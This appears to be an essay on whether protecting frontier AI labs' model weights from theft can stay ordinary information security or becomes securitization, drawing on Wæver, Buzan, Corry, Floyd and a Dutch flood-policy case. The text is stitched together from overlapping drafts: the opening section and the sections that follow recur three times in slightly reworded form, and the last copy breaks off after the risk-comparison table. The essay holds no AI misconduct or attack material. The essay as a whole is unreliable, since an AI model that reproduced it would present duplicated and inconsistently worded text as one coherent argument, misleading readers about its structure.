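# Protecting frontier AI labs from theft: ordinary information security or securitization?

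## What securitization theory means by security

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time. Each model is physically a set of files. Training a model means adjusting a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. All the money and computing time go into producing these weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A lab may not notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. A government that could not have trained the model itself might still manage to steal it.

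Suppose two people must approve every transfer of a lab's model weights. The lab's security engineers can introduce this rule the way a bank introduces a rule about its vault. Managers weigh the delay against the protection, and they change the rule if it proves a nuisance. Alternatively, a government can impose the same rule by emergency order, on the ground that the nation will not survive if a named rival gets the weights. The two cases differ in who decides, who may object, and what other measures the same justification could later permit.

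Securitization theory, a branch of international relations, studies how political leaders turn an issue into a matter of security by the way they present it, and how this can free them from rules that would otherwise bind them. For AI labs, the question is whether they can be protected from theft without treating the threat as an emergency that overrides those rules.

### Security as a speech act

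The theory came out of a dispute in the 1990s about what "security" should cover. Traditionally the word meant the military defence of the state. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) recounts that a newer generation of scholars wanted to add human rights, poverty and the environment. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, who became known as the "Copenhagen School", thought this was risky. They argued that calling something a security matter tends to put the state in charge of it and can set off responses that escalate beyond the control of courts and parliaments.

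Wæver's 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, rejects two assumptions that the would-be reformers had taken over from the traditionalists. Both camps treated security as a condition that exists before anyone talks about it, and both assumed that more of it is better. Wæver argues that security is a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for an utterance that does something rather than describing something. For example, a person who says "I promise" has thereby promised. In the same way, when a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, that person claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

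Wæver argues that calling something a "security" problem brings a particular argument with it. As diplomats and generals have used the term, a security problem is one that could end the state's existence as a self-governing unit. If that happened, every other question on the state's agenda would become irrelevant, so the security problem has to come first. He compares this to war. Going to war is a political decision, but once a state is at war it must commit everything it has or lose, so it stops weighing its aims against the sacrifices they require and tries only to win. Leaders who present pollution or migration as a threat to national survival apply the same reasoning to those issues.

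In *Security*, the 1998 book that became the theory's standard statement, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde turned this into a method for distinguishing securitization from ordinary politicization. Its parts are easiest to see in an example, such as a minister telling parliament that a rival state is about to obtain a certain AI model, that the country will then be unable to defend itself, and that the ministry must take over the lab tonight.

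- The minister is the securitizing actor, the one who declares that something faces a threat to its existence. Such actors usually hold office or have some other authority, because an audience has to take them seriously.
- The country is the referent object, the thing said to need protection. It must have a recognised claim to survive. States are the usual case, but a species, a religious community or an economy can fill the role.
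- The rival's possession of the model is the existential threat.
- Parliament is the audience. In other cases it might be the public, or a small circle of officials or generals.
- Taking over the lab without the usual legal process is the exceptional measure, an action that breaks or bypasses the rules that would otherwise apply.

To tell whether someone is securitizing an issue, one has to look at the structure of their argument, because the word "security" alone is weak evidence. A lab with a chief security officer and a security budget is using the word in its everyday sense, which also covers a locked bicycle, and Wæver separates that sense from the one he analyses. Hansen and Nissenbaum's *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* points out that the 1998 book allows for someone to securitize an issue without using the word, although the book does little to work out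 what that implies. A speech about "winning the race or losing everything" might be an example.

### Attempts and successes

The Copenhagen School calls the minister's speech a securitizing move, an attempt that becomes a securitization only when the audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measures. The move fails if parliament dismisses the threat. It also fails if parliament agrees that theft of the weights is a serious problem but tells the minister to draft a bill instead of accepting the measures.

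Wæver's main historical example is the failure of security claims in Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, governments there could treat almost any unwelcome contact with the West as a threat to the survival of the system, and could back that claim with force. In Wæver's reading, the decisive loss of belief happened inside the ruling elites, where nobody was still willing to call for order. He concludes more generally that leaders raise the stakes when they invoke security, and that if the attempt fails, they lose more authority than they would have lost from the original challenge.

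It is hard to tell when a securitizing move has succeeded. Climate change is the standard example, since politicians have called it an existential threat for years. Oels (2012) found no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures to deal with it, and concluded that its securitization had failed by the Copenhagen School's own standard. That standard is demanding, because even widespread and sincere alarm does not meet it if the rules stay in force.

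Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, would change the standard for success, objecting that academics have been setting it when practitioners should. Floyd's alternative has three conditions: somebody identifies a threat that justifies a response, a relevant agent then changes its behaviour, and the securitizing actor justifies the change by pointing to that threat. No audience has to approve, and the new behaviour doesn't have to break a rule, so a lab that installed better locks and cited the danger of foreign spies as the reason could count as a case of securitization. This definition may suit studies of how officials behave, but it would make the question about labs trivial, because almost any serious defence against state theft would qualify. The Copenhagen definition separates the two things at issue here, protecting the weights and suspending the rules.

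The theory has a limitation that matters for labs. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald argues that the framework focuses too narrowly on speeches by dominant actors, on the single moment when such an actor intervenes, and on the naming of threats as the only way of giving security a meaning. A company could gradually move far towards emergency treatment without any of these, for instance through an unannounced hiring practice. Looking for dramatic speeches is a sensible start, but the analysis also has to cover what people do.

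### From unnoticed to securitized

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a scale with three positions. Non-politicized issues are at one end; the state leaves them alone and the public does not debate them. Politicized issues are in the middle. They are part of public policy, so governments make decisions about them, spend money on them and answer for the results. Securitized issues are at the other end; debate stops and officials act fast, breaking normal legal and social rules if necessary. Issues can move in either direction, and moving back from the securitized end is called desecuritization.

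Hansen and Nissenbaum found a flaw at the near end. If an issue is public at all, then somebody is either regulating it or talking about it, so the non-politicized category, taken literally, is empty. They suggest redefining it as the home of issues that attract little attention and that people regulate by consensus and technical measures. This is a real improvement for the purpose of thinking about labs. The rules for who may log in to a company's servers are mostly of this kind. They exist, they matter, and nobody holds a rally about them. (The same authors also warn that presenting a contested issue as merely technical, which they call technification, can be a political act in itself.)

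A lab's own access rules would be at the non-politicized end of this scale. A bill that sets minimum protections for model weights, with hearings, lobbying and a right of appeal, would be politicized. The minister's overnight takeover would be securitized. A measure's place on the scale does not depend on how strict it is, since the bill could require more of the lab than the minister does.

### Real threats and ordinary treatment

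Securitization theorists set aside the question of whether a threat is real, although they are commonly misread as claiming that threats are made up. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that securitizing an issue does not imply that it really endangers a state's survival, only that somebody has persuasively portrayed it that way. A danger can also be real and never become securitized. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road traffic, which kills many more people each year than terrorism does but which governments handle with speed limits and driving tests. Terrorism, at least since September 2001, has served as a justification for mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

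Proof that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal a lab's model weights is a good reason for strong security, but it is not yet a reason for emergency powers. A politician's speech about stolen weights can also be a securitizing move even if the weights really are at risk.

Members of the Copenhagen School usually prefer to keep issues out of the security category, or to get them back out. Wæver's slogan for this was "less security, more politics!" One reason is the risk of abuse, since the people who decide what counts as a security problem gain powers from the decision. Wæver thought this was hard to avoid. Another reason is that security talk crowds out other ways of handling a problem, because proposals to bargain, compensate or wait sound irresponsible once the issue is survival.

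In Wæver's account, security and insecurity both involve having a security problem, so they aren't opposites. Insecurity is having the problem and no response to it, and security is having the problem and some response. People who have no such problem don't think about their situation in these terms at all. Adding security measures therefore can't end an emergency, since each new measure confirms that the emergency is still on. In the Cold War, Western advocates of détente tried a different way out of the emergency, by persuading Eastern governments to treat contact with the West as a challenge they could manage by ordinary means. The equivalent for AI labs is a practical question for later.

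The best argument against this preference rests on the mobilizing power that the Copenhagen School itself describes. Buzan observed that talk of national security is an enormously effective way to set priorities and get people to act. Critics of the school have said that some problems, usually citing climate change, are so dire that they ought to be securitized for this reason. The same argument would apply to the theft of model weights if it could be catastrophic and labs were doing too little to prevent it. Anyone making that argument would then have to show that ordinary politics is too slow or too weak to deal with the problem, which is a factual claim that could turn out to be true.

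### Risk as a middle category

Much of what governments do about danger is not well described as either an emergency or normal politics. Nuclear inspectors, food safety agencies and flood engineers deal with possible disasters every working day without suspending the law or treating the disaster as one consideration among many.

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, offered an account of this middle ground that distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. People who argue about threats want to stop whoever or whatever is about to strike, while people who argue about risks want to change the conditions and expect to go on doing so indefinitely. Corry named the second process "riskification" and held that it is distinct from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers. Other writers had suggested that risk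 was simply the new security, a way of making exceptional measures permanent and extending them to hypothetical dangers, but Corry thought this blurred the two kinds of argument.

In a lab, the threat is the foreign intelligence officer who wants the weights, and the risk is that six hundred employees can read them or that a server holding them has an unmonitored internet connection. Removing the connection protects against the officer, a criminal gang, a disgruntled engineer and an honest mistake, so the lab doesn't need to predict which of these it will face.

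Mark Rhinard and colleagues (2024) set out three approaches side by side, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted their scheme to study AI. In the table, "grammar" means the form of the argument.

| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something is about to do direct harm, perhaps fatal, to an object people value | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | People can measure, adjust and change the object |
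| Political aim | Defend the object against a threat from outside | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading the object off against other goods |
| Effect | Justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Justifies precautions, including safety margins | Justifies compromises with other goods |

The table lists secrecy as an exceptional measure, but companies routinely keep trade secrets, and the weights of a commercial model are often among them. A lab's secrecy starts to look exceptional when it also shuts out the courts, legislators or regulators who could normally check what the lab is doing.

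Scholars disagree about whether the middle column belongs under securitization. Corry says it does not, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells speak of "risk-based securitization", and others put risk and threat on one continuum, with threat at the extreme end. The disagreement matters for labs because it concerns whether precaution leaves the normal rules in force. Corry treats precaution as a long-term way of governing, separate from exceptional measures. Corry was answering writers who held that talk of risk makes exceptional measures permanent. Mees and Surian (2023), in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, cite scholars of the single continuum who expect a milder but indefinite state of emergency. A lab rule defended as a precaution could therefore turn out to be an exceptional measure with no end date.

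## What securitization theory means by security

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models of its time. Each model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The money and computing time spent on training go into producing these numbers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so a lab may not notice the theft. A government that could not have trained the model itself might still manage to steal it.

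Suppose two people must approve every transfer of a lab's weights. The lab's security engineers could introduce this rule as a bank would introduce one for its vault. Managers would weigh the delay against the protection and change the rule if it proved a nuisance. Alternatively, a government could impose the rule by emergency order, on the ground that the nation will not survive if a named rival gets the weights. The rule is the same, but the cases differ in who decides, who may object, and what else the same justification could later permit.

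Securitization theory, a branch of international relations, studies how political leaders turn an issue into a matter of security by the way they present it, and how this can free them from rules that would otherwise bind them. For AI labs, the question is whether they can be protected from theft without the issue being treated as an emergency that justifies setting such rules aside.

### Security as a speech act

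The theory came out of a dispute in the 1990s about what "security" should cover. Traditionally the word meant the military defence of the state. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) recounts, a newer generation of scholars wanted to add human rights, poverty and the environment. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, now called the Copenhagen School, thought this was risky. They argued that calling something a security matter tends to put the state in charge of it and can set off responses that escalate beyond the control of the legal and political system.

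In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, Wæver rejected two assumptions that the would-be reformers had inherited from the traditionalists. The first was that security exists before anyone talks about it, and the second was that more of it is better. He argued that security is a speech act, an utterance that does something rather than describing something. The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. For example, saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising. Similarly, when representatives of the state call a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

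Wæver argues that the word "security" has such force because it implies a particular argument. In international politics, a security problem has come to mean one that could end the state's existence as a self-governing unit. If the state fails to deal with it, every other question on its agenda becomes irrelevant, so it has to come first. Wæver compares this to war. Going to war is a political decision, but once a state is at war it has to use everything it has, and the single aim of winning replaces the usual weighing of aims and costs. Leaders who present pollution or migration as a threat to national survival apply the same reasoning to those issues.

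*Security*, the 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde that became the theory's standard statement, turned this into a method for telling securitization apart from ordinary politicization. An example shows the parts most easily. A minister might tell parliament that a rival state is about to obtain a certain AI model, that the country will then be unable to defend itself, and that the ministry must take over the lab tonight.

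- The minister is the securitizing actor, the one who declares that something faces a threat to its existence. Such actors usually hold office or have some other authority, because an audience has to take them seriously.
- The country is the referent object, the thing that supposedly needs protection. It must have a legitimate claim to survive. States are the usual case, but a species, a religious community or an economy can fill the role.
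- The rival's possession of the model is the existential threat.
- Parliament is the audience. In other cases it might be the public, or a small circle of officials or generals.
- Taking over the lab without the usual legal process is the exceptional measure, an action that breaks or bypasses the rules that would otherwise apply.

Whether someone is securitizing an issue depends on the structure of their argument, not on whether they use the word "security". A lab with a chief security officer and a security budget is using the word in its everyday sense, in which a locked bicycle is also secure, and Wæver separates that sense from the one he analyses. Hansen and Nissenbaum point out in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* that the 1998 book accepts that an issue can be securitized without the word, but does little to work out what that implies. A speech about winning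 the AI race or losing everything might be an example.

### Attempts and successes

The minister's speech is an attempt at securitization, which the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move. It succeeds when the audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measures. The move fails if Parliament dismisses the threat. It also fails if Parliament agrees that theft of the weights is a serious problem but tells the minister to draft a bill, because Parliament has then accepted the threat but not the need for the measures.

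Wæver's main historical example is a failed securitization. For decades, the governments of Eastern Europe could treat almost any unwelcome contact with the West as a threat to the survival of the system, and could back that claim with force. That stopped working in 1989. Wæver thinks the decisive loss of belief was within the ruling elites, where nobody was willing any longer to stand up and call for order. He concludes more generally that leaders who invoke security raise the stakes and risk some of their general authority to fend off one specific challenge.

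Whether a securitizing move has succeeded can be hard to judge. Climate change is the standard hard case. Politicians have called it a security threat for years, but Oels (2012) found no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures to deal with it, and concluded that its securitization had failed by the Copenhagen School's own standard. By that standard, a move fails if the rules stay in force, even when alarm is widespread and sincere.

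Some scholars would change the standard. In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, Floyd objects that academics have been deciding what counts as successful securitization when practitioners should. Floyd's alternative has three conditions: somebody identifies a threat that justifies a response, a relevant agent then changes its behaviour, and the securitizing actor justifies the change by pointing to that threat. These conditions don't require an audience to approve or the new behaviour to break a rule, so a lab that installed better locks and explained them by the danger of foreign spies could count as securitization. This definition may suit studies of how officials behave, but it would make the question about labs trivial, because almost any serious defence against state theft would qualify. The Copenhagen definition separates the two things at issue here, protecting the weights and suspending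 the rules.

McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argues that securitization theory is too narrow in three ways. Its users concentrate on speeches by dominant actors, on the moment when such an actor intervenes, and on naming threats as the only way to give security a meaning. But a company could go a long way towards treating theft as an emergency without any speech, for instance through an unannounced hiring practice, so one has to look at what people do as well as what they say.

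### From unnoticed to securitized

Buzan and colleagues place public issues on a scale with three positions. Non-politicized issues, at one end, are those the state leaves alone and the public does not debate. Politicized issues, in the middle, are part of public policy, and governments make decisions about them and spend money on them. Securitized issues, at the other end, are those where debate stops and officials act fast, breaking normal legal and social rules if necessary. Issues can move in either direction, and moving one back from the securitized end is called desecuritization.

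Hansen and Nissenbaum found a flaw at the near end. If an issue is public at all, then somebody is either regulating it or talking about it, so the non-politicized category, taken literally, is empty. They suggest redefining it as the home of issues that attract little attention and that people regulate by consensus and technical measures. This is a real improvement for thinking about labs. The rules for who may log in to a company's servers are mostly of this kind. They exist, they matter, and nobody holds a rally about them. (The same authors also warn that presenting an issue as purely technical, which they call technification, makes it look politically neutral.)

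On this scale, a lab's own access rules would be non-politicized. A bill that sets minimum protections for model weights, with hearings, lobbying and a right of appeal, would be politicized. The minister's overnight takeover would be securitized. A measure's place on the scale does not depend on how strict it is, because the bill could require stronger security than the minister does.

### Real threats and ordinary treatment

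Securitization theorists set aside the question of whether a threat is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that securitizing an issue does not imply that it really endangers a state's survival, only that somebody has persuasively portrayed it that way. A real danger may also never be securitized. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road traffic, which kills many more people each year than terrorism does. People accept those deaths, and governments handle the danger with speed limits and driving tests. Terrorism, however, has served to justify large-scale surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, at least since September 2001.

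Proof that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal model weights is a good reason to protect them well, but not yet a reason for emergency powers. The weights may still be at risk even if a politician's speech about stolen weights was a securitizing move.

Members of the Copenhagen School usually prefer to keep issues out of the security category, or to get them back out. Wæver's slogan for this was "less security, more politics!" One reason is the risk of abuse. The people who decide what counts as a security problem gain powers from that decision, and Wæver saw no easy way to prevent them from using it for their own ends. They can also change the rules at any moment, which makes them hard to oppose. Another reason is that treating an issue as a matter of survival crowds out other ways of handling it, because proposals to bargain, compensate or wait then sound irresponsible.

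For Wæver, security and insecurity both involve having a security problem, and they differ in whether there is some response to it. People without such a problem don't think about their situation in these terms at all. So a society cannot end an emergency simply by adding more emergency measures. Western advocates of détente in the Cold War tried another way out, by encouraging Eastern governments to treat contact with the West as a challenge they could manage by ordinary means.

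The best argument against this preference comes from the mobilizing power that the Copenhagen School itself describes. Buzan, in a passage that Wæver quotes, observed that the security label is a useful way of signalling danger and setting priorities. Critics of the school have said that some problems, such as the climate crisis, are so dire that leaders ought to securitize them for this reason. The same argument would apply to AI labs if weight theft could be catastrophic and labs were doing too little about it. Its proponents would then have to show that ordinary politics is too slow or too weak for the job, which is a factual claim that could turn out to be true.

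### Risk as a middle category

Much of what governments do about danger doesn't fit well into either of the categories used so far, emergency and normal politics. Nuclear inspectors and food safety agencies, for example, deal with possible disasters every day. They neither suspend the law nor treat a possible disaster as one consideration among many.

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, described this middle ground. Other writers had suggested that risk was simply the new security, a way of making exceptional measures permanent and extending them to hypothetical dangers. Corry thought this blurred the difference between threats, which cause harm directly, and risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. People who argue about threats want to stop whoever or whatever is about to strike, whereas people who argue about risks want to change the conditions and expect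 to keep doing so for a long time. Corry named the second process "riskification" and held that it is distinct from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers.

In a lab, the threat is the foreign intelligence officer who wants the model weights, while the risk is that hundreds of employees can read them or that a server holding them has an unmonitored internet connection. Removing that connection protects against the officer, a criminal gang, a disgruntled engineer and an honest mistake, so the lab doesn't need to decide which of these it will face.

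Rhinard and colleagues (2024) compared the approaches in a scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted for the study of AI. In the table, "grammar" means the form of the argument.

| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something will do direct harm, perhaps fatal, to an object people value | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | People can measure, adjust and change the object |
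| Political aim | Defend the object against a threat from outside | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading the object off against other goods |
| Effect | Justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Justifies precautions, including safety margins | Justifies compromises with other goods |

The table lists secrecy as an exceptional measure, but companies routinely keep trade secrets, and the weights of a commercial model are often among them. A lab's secrecy starts to look exceptional when it also shuts out the courts, legislators or regulators who could normally check what the lab is doing.

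Scholars disagree about whether the middle column counts as securitization. Corry says it does not. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the term "risk-based securitization", and *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) follows a line of work that puts risk and threat on one continuum. The disagreement reflects a fair worry that precaution, unlike an emergency, can go on indefinitely. Some of the writers who do count it as securitization describe the result as a milder but permanent state of emergency.

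### The same flood, three ways

Dutch flood defence illustrates the three columns. Mees and Surian read 19 national policy documents and interviewed seven policy makers and experts to find out how far the Dutch government treats adaptation to climate change as a matter of threat or of risk. They looked for threat words like "emergency" and "survival" and risk words like "probability" and "resilience". They also examined who was in charge and what tools those people used.

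One would expect threat-based treatment when a dike is giving way. The authorities order people out of their homes, soldiers arrive, and engineers can cut through a farmer's field without a consultation if they need to.

Between floods, the Netherlands mostly treats flooding as a risk to be managed, using scenarios and risk calculations. After major river floods in 1993 and 1995, and the work of a government committee created in 2006, the country established a Delta Law, a Delta Commissioner, and a fund of about 1.25 billion euros a year until 2032. It also established a Delta Program, which national, regional and local authorities update every year. Planners have moved from only fighting the water to also living with it, as in the "Room for the River" strategy, which adds nature-based measures to the usual engineering.

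Normal politics applies where flood protection competes with other uses of land. Municipalities test their own weak points, discuss the results with local interests and include the measures in their spatial plans. A council may have to choose between new houses and a meadow that can hold flood water, and people who lose out can vote against the council.

Mees and Surian say that the Dutch had securitized water safety long before climate change came up. That seems generous by the Copenhagen School's test. Legislatures routinely create laws, funds and commissioners, and Mees and Surian report no measure that broke the rules. The 2021 Delta Program even refers to an "existential task", but more planning followed. The Dutch case appears to show that a country can believe something might destroy it and still leave the matter to engineers, budgets and local councils.

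## What securitization theory means by security

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its models are stored as files. Training a model means adjusting a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The money and computing time spent on training go into producing these weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so a lab may not notice the theft. A government that could not have trained the model itself might still be able to steal it.

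Suppose a lab decides that two people must approve every transfer of its weights. Its security engineers can introduce the rule as a bank would introduce a rule about its vault. Managers weigh the delay against the protection and change the rule if it proves a nuisance. Alternatively, a government can impose the rule by emergency order, on the ground that the nation will not survive if a named rival gets the weights. The rule is the same in both cases, but they differ in who decides, who may object, and what else the same justification could later permit.

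Securitization theory, a branch of international relations, studies how political leaders turn an issue into a matter of security by the way they present it, and how this can free them from rules that would otherwise bind them. For AI labs, the question is whether they can be protected from theft without political leaders treating the threat as an emergency.

### Security as a speech act

The theory came out of a dispute in the 1990s about what "security" should cover. Traditionally, the word meant the military defence of the state. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) recounts that a newer generation of scholars wanted to add human rights, poverty and the environment. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, now known as the Copenhagen School, argued that this was risky because calling something a security matter tends to put the state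 in charge of it and can set off responses that escalate beyond the control of the legal and political system.

Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* rejects two assumptions that the would-be reformers had taken over from the traditionalists. Both camps treated security as a condition that exists before anyone talks about it, and both assumed that more of it is better. Wæver argues that security is a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of an utterance that does something rather than describing something. For example, a person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. Similarly, when a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, that person claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

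Wæver argues that calling something a security problem brings a particular argument with it. In international politics, a security problem has come to mean one that could end the state's existence as a self-governing unit. Such a problem has to come first, because if the state doesn't survive it, every other question on its agenda becomes irrelevant. Wæver compares this to war. Going to war is a political decision, but once a state is at war it has to use everything it has, and the single aim of winning replaces the usual weighing of aims and costs. Leaders who present pollution or migration as a threat to national survival apply the same reasoning to those issues.

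In *Security* (1998), which became the theory's standard statement, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde turned this into a method for telling securitization apart from ordinary politicization. The parts are easiest to see in an example, such as a minister who tells parliament that a rival state is about to obtain a certain AI model, that the country will then be unable to defend itself, and that the ministry must take over the lab tonight.

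- The minister is the securitizing actor, the one who declares that something faces a threat to its existence. Such actors usually hold office or have some other authority, because an audience has to take them seriously.
- The country is the referent object, the thing that supposedly needs protection. It must have a legitimate claim to survive. States are the usual case, but a species, a religious community or an economy can fill the role.
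- The rival's possession of the model is the existential threat.
- Parliament is the audience. In other cases it might be the public, or a small circle of officials or generals.
- Taking over the lab without the usual legal process is the exceptional measure, an action that breaks or bypasses the rules that would otherwise apply.

The word "security" alone is little evidence that an issue is being securitized. A lab with a chief security officer and a security budget is using the word in its everyday sense, in which a locked bicycle is also secure, and Wæver distinguishes that sense from the one he analyses. Hansen and Nissenbaum's *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* points out that the 1998 book allows for securitizing an issue without saying the word, but does little to work out what that implies. A speech about winning the AI race or losing everything might qualify,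 so one has to look at the structure of the argument.

### Attempts and successes

The Copenhagen School calls the minister's speech a securitizing move. It becomes a securitization only when the audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measures. The move fails if Parliament dismisses the threat. It also fails if Parliament agrees that theft of the weights is a serious problem but tells the minister to draft a bill, because Parliament has then accepted the threat but not the need for the measures.

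Wæver's main historical example is the failure of security claims in Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, governments there had been able to treat almost any unwelcome contact with the West as a threat to the system's survival, and to back that claim with force. In his reading, the decisive loss of belief happened within the ruling elites, where nobody was still willing to call for order. He draws the broader lesson that leaders who invoke security raise the stakes and risk some of their general authority to fend off one specific challenge.

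Judging whether a securitizing move has succeeded is harder than it looks. Climate change is the usual example, since politicians have talked of it as a security threat for years. Oels (2012) found no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures to deal with it, and concluded that its securitization had failed by the Copenhagen School's own standard. Under that standard, even widespread and sincere alarm is not enough if the ordinary rules stay in force.

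Some scholars would change the standard. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, objects that academics have been deciding what counts as success when practitioners should. Under Floyd's alternative, securitization succeeds when somebody identifies a threat that justifies a response, a relevant agent then changes its behaviour, and the securitizing actor justifies the change by pointing to that threat. No audience has to approve and the new behaviour doesn't have to break a rule, so a lab that installed better locks and explained them by the danger of foreign spies could count as a case of securitization. That may be a good definition for studying how officials behave, but it would make the question about labs trivial, because almost any serious defence against state theft would qualify. The Copenhagen definition distinguishes protecting the weights from suspending the rules, which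 is the distinction at issue here.

McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argues that securitization theory is too narrow. Its users concentrate on speeches by dominant actors, on the moment when such an actor intervenes, and on the naming of threats as the only way of giving security a meaning. But a lab could gradually come much closer to treating theft as an emergency without any dramatic speech, for instance through an unannounced hiring practice. Analysts therefore have to look at what people do as well as what they say.

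### From unnoticed to securitized

Buzan and colleagues place public issues on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. The state leaves non-politicized issues alone, and the public does not debate them. Politicized issues are part of public policy, so governments make decisions about them and spend money on them. When an issue is securitized, debate stops and officials act fast, breaking normal legal and social rules if necessary. Issues can move in either direction along the scale, and a move back from securitized is called desecuritization.

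Hansen and Nissenbaum found a flaw at the near end. If an issue is public at all, then somebody is either regulating it or talking about it, so the non-politicized category, taken literally, is empty. They suggest redefining it as the home of issues that attract little attention and that people regulate by consensus and technical measures. This is a real improvement for thinking about labs. The rules for who may log in to a company's servers are mostly of this kind. They exist, they matter, and nobody holds a rally about them. (The same authors also describe how presenting an issue as purely technical, which they call technification, makes it look politically neutral.)

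On this scale, a lab's own access rules would be at the non-politicized end. A bill that sets minimum protections for model weights, with hearings, lobbying and a right of appeal, would be politicized. The minister's overnight takeover would be securitized. The position doesn't depend on how strict the measures are, since the bill could require stronger protections than the minister does.

### Real threats and ordinary treatment

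Securitization theorists set aside the question of whether a threat is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that securitizing an issue does not imply that it really endangers a state's survival, only that somebody has persuasively portrayed it that way. A real danger may also never be securitized. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road traffic, which kills many more people each year than terrorism does. People accept those deaths, and governments handle the danger with speed limits and driving tests. Terrorism, by contrast, has served to justify large-scale surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, at least since September 2001.

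Proof that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal model weights is a good reason for strong information security at the labs, but not yet a reason for emergency powers. A politician's speech about stolen weights can be a securitizing move even if the weights really are at risk.

Members of the Copenhagen School usually prefer to keep issues out of the security category, or to get them back out. Wæver's slogan for this was "less security, more politics!" One reason is that the people who decide what counts as a security problem also gain powers from the decision, and he saw no easy way to prevent them from using it for their own ends. They are hard to oppose because they can change the rules at any moment. Security talk also crowds out other ways of handling a problem, because proposals to bargain, compensate or wait sound irresponsible once the issue is survival.

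In Wæver's account, security and insecurity both involve having a security problem, though most people think of them as opposites. Insecurity is having the problem with no response to it, and security is having it with some response. People who have no such problem don't think about their situation in these terms at all. A society therefore cannot leave an emergency behind simply by adding more emergency measures. During the Cold War, Western advocates of détente tried another way out by encouraging Eastern governments to treat contact with the West as a challenge they could manage by ordinary means.

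The best argument against this preference is that securitization can mobilize action, as the Copenhagen School itself recognizes. Buzan, in a passage that Wæver quotes, called the security label a useful way to signal danger and set priorities. Critics of the school have said that some problems, such as the climate crisis, are so dire that leaders ought to securitize them for this reason. The same argument would apply to AI labs if weight theft could be catastrophic and the labs were doing too little to prevent it. Its proponents would then have to show that ordinary politics is too slow or too weak to address the problem, which is a factual claim that could turn out to be true.

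### Risk as a middle category

Much of what governments do about danger doesn't fit well into either of the categories discussed so far, emergency and normal politics. Nuclear inspectors and food safety agencies deal with possible disasters every day without suspending the law or treating disaster as one consideration among many.

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, described this middle ground by distinguishing threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. People who argue about threats want to stop whoever or whatever is about to strike, whereas people who argue about risks want to change the conditions and expect to keep doing so for a long time. Corry named the second process "riskification" and held that it is distinct from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers. He thought that other writers had blurred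 the two kinds of argument by suggesting that risk was the new security, a way of making exceptional measures permanent and extending them to merely hypothetical dangers.

In a lab, the threat is a foreign intelligence officer who wants the weights, while the risk is that hundreds of employees can read them or that a server holding them has an unmonitored connection to the internet. Removing the connection protects against that officer, a criminal gang, a disgruntled engineer and an honest mistake, so the lab doesn't need to predict which of these it will face.

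Rhinard and colleagues (2024) compared the approaches in a scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted for the study of AI. In the table, "grammar" means the form of the argument.

| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something will do direct harm, perhaps fatal, to an object people value | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | People can measure, adjust and change the object |
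| Political aim | Defend the object against a threat from outside | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading the object off against other goods |
| Effect | Justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Justifies precautions, including safety margins | Justifies compromises with other goods |

The table lists secrecy as an exceptional measure, but companies routinely keep trade secrets, which often include the weights of commercial models. A lab's secrecy starts to look exceptional when it also shuts out the courts, legislators or regulators who could normally check what the lab is doing.

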